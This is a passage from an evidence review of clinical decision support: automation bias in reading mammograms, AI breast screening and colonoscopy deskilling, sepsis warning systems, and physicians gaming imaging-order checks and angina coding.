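The very experienced group had practised for more than 15 years on average, according to Inside Precision Medicine, and still got most of these mammograms wrong. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the harm from wrong suggestions with the help from right ones. If right suggestions helped at all, the harm alone is smaller than the gap. *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the suggestions were wrong 12 times in 40, far more often than in real systems, and that no patient depended on the answers.

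Experts did better in a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 scans as unremarkable, but only 7 of 30 when the software falsely marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without the false marks. The study had only nine readers, so although it shows that experts can resist false marks, it is weak evidence of how often they do.

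Wrong advice can also mislead physicians when it appears to come from a person. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice lowered their accuracy by a similar amount under both labels. Replacing the computer with a human adviser who makes the same mistakes may not help much.

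Older software, which marked suspicious spots without suggesting a rating, appears to have harmed the best readers. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms with and without such marks. The original analysis had found no significant average effect. In the new one, the marks slightly helped the 44 weaker readers, whose detection of relatively easy cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, but the six strongest readers' detection of 15 difficult cancers fell by 14.5 points. This is probably because the software left many of the difficult cancers unmarked, and strong readers who would have found them alone took the missing marks as reassurance. The analysis was exploratory, and the result for the strongest readers is based on only six people. But if it is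 right, an agency that checks only whether advice helps its staff on average could overlook harm to its best people.

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) directly tested how readers are affected when a commercial AI system fails to mark a cancer. Ten readers from the English breast-screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided and again with the AI six weeks later. On the 14 cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. On the 14 healthy cases where the AI had marked something, the readers did better with the AI, and their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

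So false marks did no apparent harm here, while missing ones did a lot. One explanation is that a radiologist can check a mark by looking at one spot, but must search the whole image to check that the AI missed nothing. The system also gave each mark a score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows an image of a healthy breast that six of the ten readers had flagged unaided. When the AI marked it with scores of 35% or less, only two readers flagged it. Readers may have taken the low scores as a sign that there was little to worry about.

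The order of the readings could also explain these results, because everyone read without the AI first and with it second. If readers had become more reluctant to call women back by the second round, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, which is what happened. Eye-tracking showed slightly fewer fixations per second on the missed cancers (0.44 against 0.47), which is consistent with readers searching less, but the difference is tiny.

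### The Swedish screening trial

Experiments that focus on wrong advice cannot show whether a system does more good than harm in ordinary use, and for a long time few other studies could either. Vasey, Ursprung and colleagues (2021), in *Association of Clinician Diagnostic Performance With Machine Learning–Based Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 37 studies, with a median of four clinicians each. Of the 107 results tested for significance, 54 favoured the software and 4 were unfavourable. But in the six studies that resembled normal clinical work, 16 of 20 results showed no difference.

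The evidence is now much stronger for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every examination. With AI, the software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the lower-risk examinations and two read the higher-risk ones, with the software's findings to help them. The radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower with AI, which means most examinations had only one reader.

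Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not raise the rate of false alarms. Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, were slightly rarer with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed only to test whether AI made interval cancers much more common, and it found that AI did not.

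Sensitivity rose mostly because screening found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0. The drop in interval cancers contributed relatively little. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused illness. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not measure such overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

These results are compatible with the laboratory findings, because the experiments isolate what happens when the AI is wrong and the trial averages over everything it does. Let *m* be the share of cancers that the software misses, *L* the loss in the radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers, and *G* their gain on the cancers it flags. The software raises sensitivity overall if

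(1 − *m*) × *G* > *m* × *L*

Taib and colleagues found a loss of 32 percentage points on the cancers that the AI missed, which were 14 of the 40 in their test set. The gain on the other 26 would have to exceed 17 points to make up for it. If the AI missed only one cancer in ten, a gain of 3.6 points on the rest would be enough. Taib and colleagues deliberately filled their test set with the AI's mistakes, which would be much rarer in a screening programme. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* describes a laboratory study that was not built around wrong advice, in which 12 radiologists read mammograms with and without an approved AI system. They were more accurate with the AI, according to RSNA (2025), the radiology society that published the study.

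The Swedish trial also compared two ways of organizing the work, rather than the same radiologist with and without advice. The software selected which examinations got a second reader, so some of the benefit may have come from directing radiologists' attention to the right women. That benefit does not require anyone to judge the software's advice well. Radiologists in the trial may still have overlooked cancers because the AI left them unmarked, and the overall result would be good as long as the extra cancers found outnumbered the ones overlooked.

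A health service that screens 100,000 women can accept that trade-off, but it is harder to accept for a minister making a single decision, or for anyone whose adviser is most likely to be wrong in new situations.

### Detection rates after doctors get used to AI

A different worry is deskilling, meaning that people who work with AI become worse at working without it. The first direct clinical evidence came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI that highlights possible growths on the screen can help doctors find them. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomized trial in which the AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

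Budzyń and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI for colonoscopy. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the system arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower.

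The main objection is that nobody randomly assigned doctors to use AI or go without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients may have differed between the two periods, that detection may vary with the season, and that rates may already have been falling. Three months before and after is too short to rule these out. A comparison group of doctors at centres without AI would have helped, since a similar drop there would have suggested another cause.

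*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no such loss in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. It measured the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which needs no laboratory test. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after its removal. After adjustment for differences between patients, the final rate was no better or worse than the first. Among experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after.

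The Norwegian result for experienced doctors makes a loss of skill as large as the Polish one unlikely, although the two studies measured different things and a smaller loss remains possible. But the AI had not improved these doctors' detection, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. The less experienced doctors did benefit, but because they were still learning, ordinary improvement over nearly two years could have hidden a loss. Some of them also did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and one did only 14.

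Two other studies point in the same direction as the Norwegian one. Pedersen and colleagues describe work by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI stayed steady for three years after the AI was introduced, though ordinary improvement is again a problem over so long a period. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found better results among doctors who had first trained with AI than among those who had trained without it, but it covered only six doctors.

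The Polish and Norwegian findings may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore fade once the AI is gone. Even a temporary loss would matter if a system failed without warning, because its users would have to take over at once, still in the habit of relying on it. The Polish study comes closer to testing that situation.

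## Sepsis warnings and the hospitals that acted on them

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which each hour's delay in treatment was associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But the early signs, such as fast breathing or confusion, have many other causes. Doctors who wait to be sure may treat too late, but if they treat every suspicious case, they will give antibiotics to many people who don't need them. Sepsis is the closest clinical equivalent to a crisis because the facts are uncertain, delay is dangerous, and a warning only helps if it reaches someone who can act on it.

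It is hard to establish who had sepsis, even afterwards. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 hospital visits and counted 5,832 cases under one, 3,881 under another and 2,366 under the third. Sepsis-3, the definition researchers use most, in practice counts a patient as infected only if clinicians ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient whose infection everyone overlooked therefore doesn't count as a missed case, and a model can score well by detecting that doctors already suspect an infection.

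### The Epic model and its second version

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to many US hospitals, released a sepsis model in 2018 that gives each patient a risk score from 0 to 100. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. With warnings set to appear at a score of 6 or more, the model:

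- flagged 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18% of the total;
- caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%;
- had a positive predictive value of about 12%.

Only 183 of the sepsis patients the warning system caught had not received antibiotics in time. A doctor who examined every flagged patient would have found one of these in every 38.

Researchers often summarize the performance of such models by the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would produce an AUROC of 0.5, and the Epic model's was 0.63. Epic had reported better results. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which are too imprecise to be useful to patients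 or hospitals.

The model also seems to have relied on doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, and a doctor who orders antibiotics has usually thought of infection already. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists the use of these orders among the likely reasons for the model's poor performance. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the model's reported success at identifying high-risk patients was 87% overall, 63% before clinicians suspected sepsis and 53% before they ordered a blood culture. The model therefore did worst before anyone had ordered a culture, when a warning is most valuable.

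Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. The first was a regression with fixed weights. The second combines many decision trees and is trained on each hospital's own records, with sepsis cases identified by a clinical definition instead of billing codes. By Epic's count in August 2025, 95 organizations were using the new version and more than 100 were still using the old one.

Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. The new version did better at all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. With each version set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the new version's warnings were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the old one's. The new version's correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used to judge the severity of sepsis). But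 staff would still have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that would begin within 12 hours. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduced the number of alerts but did not make them more accurate.

The new version's scores are also unreliable in the first hour of a hospital stay unless the patient has had a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore left out patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model, which caught 60% of the remaining cases, caught at most about 42% of the total.

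These results make a good case for local validation, in which a hospital tests a model on its own patients before relying on it. The score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, even though both had trained the model on their own records. A hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected, or raise many more false alarms. The old version varied even more. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that its AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83 in earlier validations, so at the worst site it did slightly worse than chance.

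Mass General Brigham, a hospital group based in Boston, validated the new version locally by running it for almost six months without showing clinicians the scores, and waited for the results before making any decisions. This avoids a problem in the study by Wong and colleagues, where live alerts may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that made a patient count as septic. In the silent test, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold that caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases produced warnings that were right 11% of the time. The AUROC was 0.89 overall and did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate test. The new version may therefore still rely partly on doctors' early suspicions, though much less than the old one seems to have done.

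### TREWS at Johns Hopkins

Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which also learns from past records. When it flags a patient, the physician or nurse can open its analysis in the patient's record and enter whether they think the patient has sepsis. Over two years at five hospitals, it flagged about 7% of patient visits (31,591 of 469,419). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports that clinicians evaluated 89% of these alerts, 73% of them within three hours. Most comparable systems get responses to 6% to 45% of alerts, or need dedicated staff. TREWS flagged 82% of sepsis cases, and clinicians confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

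Clinicians evaluated a high proportion of the alerts but rejected most of those they evaluated. The design requires a judgement but allows clinicians to disagree, so it avoids the main drawback of the near-hard stop on warfarin orders, which pushed doctors towards one particular answer. It also records disagreement in a form that reviewers can check later.

In the best-known result, patients with sepsis whom TREWS flagged had 18.7% lower mortality when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody evaluated it in that time, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*. Nobody randomly assigned clinicians to respond promptly or slowly, although Mirugwe calls this research a trial, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, Freethink notes that an overwhelmed team might leave an alert unanswered and also look after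 its patients less well. The researchers adjusted for as many such differences as they could, but hospital records don't fully show how stretched a team was.

All of these patients were in hospitals that used TREWS, so the comparison cannot show how many would have died without it. A doctor who confirms an alert in ten minutes might have recognized the sepsis just as quickly without the alert.

The size of the difference is another reason for doubt. Johns Hopkins patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours got their first antibiotic order about 1.85 hours sooner than those whose alerts were dismissed or left unanswered. If each hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, the earlier treatment should lower deaths by about 7%. An 18.7% reduction would require treatment about five hours earlier. Prompt confirmation may have helped in other ways, such as by getting fluids started,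 and the 4% figure is itself only an association. Still, part of the 18.7% probably reflects differences between the patients or their care teams. The lead researcher, Suchi Saria, also has a commercial interest, because she founded Bayesian Health to develop the system, according to Scientific American.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians at one of the hospitals, and their answers help explain why so many responded. The hospital's previous alert had used fixed rules, and one physician called it "irritating" because it kept prompting for a lactate test after the doctor had ruled out sepsis. With TREWS, clinicians could question the developers and ask for changes to the display and the sensitivity of the alerts. Few understood how the model worked, and some wrongly believed that it checked measurements against fixed limits, as the old one had, but this didn't bother them much.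 They came to trust it by watching how it performed on patients they knew, and through colleagues' recommendations and published tests.

Their feedback also led the developers to delay each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction. This reduced the lead time, but a clinician at the bedside could then find evidence for or against the warning. Clinicians might have learned to dismiss earlier alerts, which would have been harder to check. Developers of warning systems for officials would face the same trade-off, because the earliest warnings tend to have the least visible evidence behind them.

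The interviews cover a single hospital, and people with a stake in TREWS helped run them. Clinicians said they followed their own judgement when they disagreed with the system, but several worried that colleagues would follow the tool instead of assessing patients. We can't tell from interviews which description is more accurate.

### The Saudi randomized trial

The strongest evidence that a sepsis warning can save lives comes from a much simpler system. Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards*, tested an alert that appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. The trial covered 45 wards in five Saudi hospitals. At first the alert ran on every ward without staff seeing it. About every two months, staff on five more wards, chosen at random, began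 to see it.

Among 60,055 patients, those on wards with visible alerts were 15% less likely to die in hospital within 90 days, after statistical adjustment (relative risk 0.85, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.93). The unadjusted death rates were nearly the same, at 3.2% with visible alerts and 3.1% without, according to Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials.

The results needed some adjustment because the trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021 and more wards showed the alert as it went on, so patients with visible alerts tended to arrive later. Of the patients on wards with visible alerts, 11.8% had Covid-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the others, and more of them had weakened immune systems. If a sicker group died at the same rate as a healthier one, something may well have helped it. But the estimated size of the benefit depends on how well the statistical model separated the effect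 of the alert from everything else that changed during the pandemic.

The changes in treatment also look small for such a large effect. The trial's estimate of one death avoided for every 206 patients screened implies about 143 fewer deaths. Among the 4,299 patients with a visible alert, 14.4% had intravenous fluids ordered within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of those with a silent alert, a difference of about 330 patients. Another 370 or so received new antibiotics at some point during their stay. These extra treatments would have had to save lives at a very high rate to account for 143 fewer deaths. Earlier treatment and closer observation could have contributed too, but the true benefit may be smaller than 15%.

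Some outcomes were worse with visible alerts. More patients had an emergency call for cardiac arrest or a similar crisis, and more started dialysis or another kidney replacement treatment. The adjusted odds of a *Clostridioides difficile* infection, a gut infection that antibiotics can bring on, were 30% higher. Other outcomes improved. For example, fewer patients needed drugs to support their blood pressure. A hospital that measured only how quickly patients got antibiotics after it introduced such an alert would miss the harms.

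### Who received the warning and what they had to do

The three systems differed in how hospitals used them as well as in how they identified patients.

| | Epic, first version | TREWS | Saudi alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for a warning | Score with fixed weights | Machine-learned score plus a sign of organ dysfunction | Two of three simple signs |
| Who received it | Up to each hospital | Bedside physicians and nurses | The patient's nurse and physician |
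| Expected response | Up to each hospital | Enter whether the patient has sepsis | Acknowledge the alert, document it and consider set actions |
| Share of alerts answered | 13% at one health system | 89% | Nurses 73%, physicians 72% |

Mirugwe cites the 13% figure for 2023. The rates are not strictly comparable, because acknowledging an alert takes less thought than evaluating one. The Saudi hospitals also trained ward staff in how to respond, according to NEJM Journal Watch. Their rule was crude and the same on every ward, so neither a sophisticated model nor local tuning can explain the trial's result.

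The response rate limits how much good a warning can do. For every 1,000 hospitalizations at Michigan, the first Epic model flagged 181 patients, of whom about five had sepsis and had not received antibiotics in time. If staff had answered 13% of the warnings, without knowing which were right, they would have reached fewer than one of those five, while answering 89% would have reached about four but required examining 161 patients. A better-organized response helps with any model, but with a poor model staff have to examine many patients for each one they help.

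Two smaller randomized trials suggest that the benefit also depends on how long treatment was delayed before the alert was introduced. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes an emergency department where a sepsis flag also notified a pharmacist. The median time from arrival to antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3 hours, and patients spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital. In a Thai hospital, a machine-learning alert with an excellent AUROC of 0.93 shortened the median time by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Staff there were already fast, so even a near-perfect warning could not have saved much time.

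Some hospitals have changed how warnings reach staff. *An electronic warning system helps reduce the time to diagnosis of sepsis* describes a hospital in Brazil where the system at first emailed alerts to the telephone operators, who then informed the ward nurse. Other hospitals add a sepsis response team, which sees flagged patients so that the ward doctor does not have to interrupt other work. *The impact of a multifaceted intervention including sepsis electronic alert system* describes a hospital that combined a team with an alert. Before building the alert, its staff traced how patients moved from the emergency department to intensive care and looked for the causes of poor treatment. A warning addresses late recognition, but not the other causes they found, which were that staff knew too little about the recommended treatment and that the process was too complicated.

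All this suggests that a warning is worth little without an organized response, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Mirugwe argues that involving clinicians in the design was probably a major reason why TREWS did better than Epic's model, but acknowledges that the two also differed in their training data, definition of sepsis and institutional support. TREWS was also more accurate. With so many differences, nobody can say how much each one contributed.

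Pooling more studies does not settle whether sepsis alerts themselves reduce deaths. *From AUC to Action* (Kshatri, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency-department studies in which alerts were associated with 19% lower mortality. But much of the research on sepsis alerts compares a hospital before and after it introduced one, when other aspects of care may have improved too. A review for AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, found 36 such studies without a separate comparison group. Hospitals also tend to introduce several changes at once. *Impact of manual sepsis screening in hospitalized adult patients*, a review of screening by staff rather than software, found that 11 of 17 studies combined screening with another change, most often a new treatment protocol.

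Even the Saudi trial tested the visible alert, the training and the response procedure together. To measure how much the response contributes, a hospital would have to show the same alert on every ward and randomly choose which wards get a response team. None of the trials described here did that.

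## Imaging-order checks and strategic answers

A sepsis alert works mostly from measurements already in the patient's record. Other systems depend on what the doctor enters, and a doctor who knows which answers lead to which advice can game them, which means giving false, selective or slanted input to get the output one wants. Some of the best medical evidence of gaming comes from software that checks orders for expensive scans.

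Such software exists because doctors order many scans that patients don't need. *Clinical decision support for high-cost imaging* (Doyle, Abraham and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that these may make up as much as 30% of diagnostic imaging in the US. Aurora Health Care, the largest health system in Wisconsin, introduced such a check in December 2016. A doctor who wants a CT scan of the head picks the scan from one menu and the reason for it from another. The software adds the patient's age and sex and looks up a score from 1 to 9, which a committee of the American College of Radiology has agreed for that combination. If the score is below 7 and another test would score higher, a pop-up shows the score and lists alternatives. The original order stands unless the doctor cancels it or switches to an alternative.

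For a head CT, "headache" scores 3 and "thunderclap headache" scores 9. A thunderclap headache is sudden and severe and can mean bleeding in the brain, so the higher score makes medical sense. But the software can't check how suddenly the headache began, and a doctor who has seen the pop-up a few times may well know which menu entry avoids it.

### Wrong entries at Brigham and Women's Hospital

Researchers can rarely check such answers, but they could check one that the emergency department at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston required, because the laboratory had the true results. Doctors there who ordered a CT scan for a suspected blood clot in the lung had to enter the result of a D-dimer blood test. A normal result means a clot is unlikely if the patient is otherwise at low risk. The software first worked out the patient's risk from the doctor's other answers. If the risk was high,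 the order went through. If it was low, the order went through only if the doctor entered a raised D-dimer, and entering a normal one brought up advice not to scan.

Gupta and Raja (2014), in *Examining clinical decision support integrity*, compared the two sets of results for 1,296 patients with such orders in 2011. Doctors had entered the D-dimer accurately for 1,175 patients (90.7%). In 55 of the remaining 121 cases, the wrong entry prevented an alert (45% of the errors and 4.2% of all the orders). Ridley, in *Study finds docs aren't 'gaming' decision-support software*, reports that in 15 of these 55 cases the doctor entered a raised result although a normal one was already available. In the other 40, the doctor stated that nobody had ordered the test although the laboratory returned a normal result.

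Gupta and Raja conclude only that a small proportion of entries "may be intentionally erroneous". They could see what the doctor entered and what the laboratory found, but not what the doctor knew or wanted. An emergency doctor might say there was no test without knowing that a colleague had ordered one. Doctors also cancelled 21 of the 55 scans, which would be surprising if they had lied to get them. The other 34 scans found no clot.

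None of the remaining 66 errors affected the doctor's work, so apparently nobody triggered an unwarranted alert by mistake. That pattern looks like motive, but it could also arise because doctors would probably have noticed and corrected a slip that brought up an alert.

The 4.2% could also be an underestimate of gaming. Doctors with a high-risk patient or a truly raised D-dimer had no reason to enter anything false, so the rate among doctors who had one must be higher. The comparison also covered only the blood test, so if a doctor exaggerated the patient's other risk factors, which would have got the scan whatever the D-dimer showed, the study would have counted the entry as accurate.

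Even so, open disagreement was much more common than possible gaming. Gupta told Ridley that adherence to the guidelines had improved to 75%, so a quarter of orders did not follow them. Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding* describes a similar study of a trauma centre's emergency department, where doctors could reject the software's advice without lying and did so in over 19% of lung-clot scans. The odds of finding a clot in those scans were about half as high as in scans that followed the advice, so the advice had some value.

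### Orders that the software never scores

A doctor can also avoid the check without entering anything false. If the order form accepts free text, the doctor can type a reason the software doesn't recognize, and the order goes through without a score.

Unscored orders were a major problem in the Medicare Imaging Demonstration, a trial of these checks that began in 2011. Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Timbie, Hussey and colleagues (2014) found in *Medicare Imaging Demonstration Final Evaluation* that the software could not link more than half of the orders to any guideline. Most clinicians did not find the guidelines useful, and many reported never seeing them. Doyle and colleagues report that about two-thirds of the relevant orders went unchecked and that the demonstration had little or no effect on scanning.

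We can't tell how many of these doctors were avoiding the check. Some had presumably typed the patient's problem in their own words, and others had patients whom no guideline covered. These would at most be workarounds, which are informal ways of getting a task done that skip the system's intended steps, with or without intent to deceive.

Some of the workarounds that hospital staff use produce false data. Blijleven, Koelemeijer and colleagues (2017), in *Workarounds Emerging From Electronic Health Record System Usage*, observed and interviewed 47 staff at a Dutch university hospital and identified 15 reasons for workarounds. One was that the software required information that neither the clinician nor the patient had. Another was that the right answer was missing from the menu, as when a patient needed 3.75 mg of a drug and the only choices were 2.5 and 5. The paper also cites doctors who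 order the wrong drug on purpose so that the resulting alert will suggest the right one.

*Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* (Doctor, Hennrich and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with 26 hospital staff in Germany and the US, likewise treats workarounds as a response to being blocked. The cause affects the remedy, because punishing false entries may deter a doctor who wants an unnecessary scan but doesn't help one whose true answer isn't on the menu.

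Aurora banned free text, and more than three-quarters of its expensive scans received a score. The ban probably explains much of the difference from the Medicare demonstration. But it also forces a doctor whose patient fits no menu entry to pick one that is not quite accurate.

### The Aurora trial

Aurora tested its check in a randomized trial with 3,511 doctors and other clinicians. Half saw the pop-ups for a year. The software scored the other half's orders without showing them pop-ups, and that group averaged 17 targeted scans each (scans that would have triggered a pop-up). Clinicians who saw the pop-ups ordered 1.1 fewer targeted scans each (95% interval 0.1 to 2.1), a fall of about 6%. Earlier studies that compared ordering before and after a hospital introduced such software had reported falls of 50% to 80%. But Doyle and colleagues point out that such comparisons can't easily separate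 the software's effect from whatever else the hospitals were doing about scanning at the time, or from existing trends.

The total number of expensive scans did not change significantly, but 69% of the pop-ups suggested at least one other expensive scan, so a doctor could follow the advice without ordering fewer of them. The effect of the pop-ups showed no sign of wearing off during the year.

A doctor who relabelled a headache would also have reduced the count of targeted scans without changing the total. To check for relabelling, Doyle and colleagues compared the reasons the two groups gave for their scans. Clinicians who never saw a score had no motive to pick a reason that scored well, so a difference between the groups would suggest gaming. The researchers found no significant difference (p = 0.56) and no sign that clinicians who saw the pop-ups were passing orders to colleagues who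 didn't.

The researchers call their test limited. Clinicians ordered about 108 expensive scans a year, and targeted scans fell by 1.1. If relabelling had caused that entire fall, only about 1% of the reasons would have changed, which a comparison of all the reasons could easily miss. So the trial makes widespread gaming unlikely, but it can't show how much of its small effect was real.

### The US mandate

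Aurora's clinicians could ignore the score without penalty, but in 2014 Congress passed a law to attach consequences to such scores nationally. It required anyone ordering an advanced scan for a Medicare patient to consult approved software first. The provider that carried out the scan had to report the consultation to get paid, and doctors whose ordering patterns were outliers would eventually have needed prior approval for their scans.

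The penalties never took effect, according to *Appropriate Use Criteria Program*, a page from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Participation was voluntary from July 2018, and a testing period without penalties began in January 2020. CMS extended the testing period that July because of Covid-19. In November 2021 it postponed the penalties to January 2023 at the earliest, and it later announced that testing would continue until further notice. It suspended the programme and rescinded the programme's regulations from January 2024. As of March 2026 it had set no date for a restart.

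The official reason was practical difficulty rather than gaming. In *Appropriate Use Criteria for Advanced Diagnostic Imaging* (2024), CMS said it had "exhausted all reasonable options" for making the programme work as the law required, with consultations reported on payment claims in real time. Whoever performs a scan bills for it, so proof of a consultation had to get from the ordering doctor's software to another provider's claim.

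A bill called the ROOT Act would revive the mandate in a weaker form. Doctors would attest that they had consulted the guidelines, and CMS would audit them afterwards, according to AuntMinnie's *Bipartisan bill revives Medicare medical imaging oversight*. In July 2026, supporters in the House included it in a larger bill on Medicare payments. In *Will Congress Revive Appropriate Use Criteria This Year*, Baugh (2026) thought it was unlikely to pass before the November midterm elections but could pass in the weeks after.

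Imaging Technology News' *ACR Applauds ROOT Act Inclusion in House Medicare Reform Bill* (2026) reports that Medicare is projected to save about $2 billion over ten years, or about $200 million a year. That is about 5% of what Medicare spent on expensive scans in 2014, which was just over $4 billion. The Aurora results are compatible with anything from a 5% fall in such scans to a 2% rise, so the projection is near the optimistic end of that range. If Medicare's imaging budget is larger today, the same saving would be a smaller percentage.

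Under the ROOT Act, doctors would only need to document that they had consulted the guidelines. A low score would have little effect on them, so they would have less reason to misstate why they want a scan, but also less reason to pay attention to the score.

### Angina before coronary stenting

The imaging penalties never took effect, so the best evidence on how consequences affect recorded diagnoses comes from heart procedures. A cardiologist can open a narrowed heart artery from inside, usually leaving a small tube called a stent. In 2009, US cardiology societies published criteria for when this is appropriate. Under these criteria, stenting is almost always appropriate for unstable angina, which is chest pain that is new, worsening or present at rest. For stable angina, which comes on predictably with exertion, it depends on the patient's symptoms, earlier drug treatment and stress-test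 results. No blood test separates the two conditions, so the diagnosis depends heavily on how the doctor describes the pain.

In 2011, hospitals began to receive reports on their own performance, and New York announced that Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, would no longer pay for inappropriate stenting. According to the systematic review *Appropriateness of Percutaneous Coronary Interventions*, the share of non-emergency procedures rated inappropriate fell from 26.2% in 2009 to 13.3% in 2014 nationally, and from 18.2% in 2010 to 10.6% in 2014 in New York.

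Wadhera, Sukul and colleagues (2018), in *Temporal Trends in Unstable Angina Diagnosis Codes*, looked at how hospitals coded these patients. Someone with real unstable angina normally goes into hospital, so outpatient stenting for it should be rare and its frequency should stay about the same. Instead, the number of such procedures rose in all three states they examined:

| Outpatient stenting coded as unstable angina | 2010 | 2014 |
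|---|---|---|
| New York | 242 | 3,179 |
| Michigan | 587 | 1,426 |
| Florida | 1,231 | 1,686 |

A small amount of relabelling can produce an improvement like New York's. Suppose the criteria rate 18 of every 100 non-emergency procedures as inappropriate, and hospitals recode eight or nine of those 18 as unstable angina. The inappropriate share of the remaining non-emergency procedures falls to about 10% or 11%, even though every patient gets the same treatment.

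An honest explanation is also possible, since hospitals may have coded more accurately or moved urgent procedures from inpatient to outpatient care. Wadhera and colleagues consider a move unlikely, because urgent inpatient procedures did not become less common. A commentary published with their letter more bluntly calls the change upcoding, meaning intentional misclassification. It adds that unstable angina should have been diagnosed less often, because more sensitive blood tests were by then identifying many such cases as heart attacks. But its writers say they don't know why doctors across the country would upcode, since the reports to hospitals were confidential.

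A later study, *Trends in Coded Indications for Percutaneous Coronary Interventions* (Dayoub, Nathan and colleagues, 2021), found little sign of it nationally. The study compared Medicare patients with patients at Veterans Affairs hospitals, which did not receive the reports. Between late 2009 and late 2013, the share of stenting coded as urgent rose by 7.0 percentage points in Medicare and by 4.4 points at the veterans' hospitals. The difference between the two groups did not change significantly after reporting began. Unstable angina became less common in both groups, and the increase was in heart attacks, which a blood test can confirm. Two of the researchers, Wadhera and Yeh, had signed the earlier letter.

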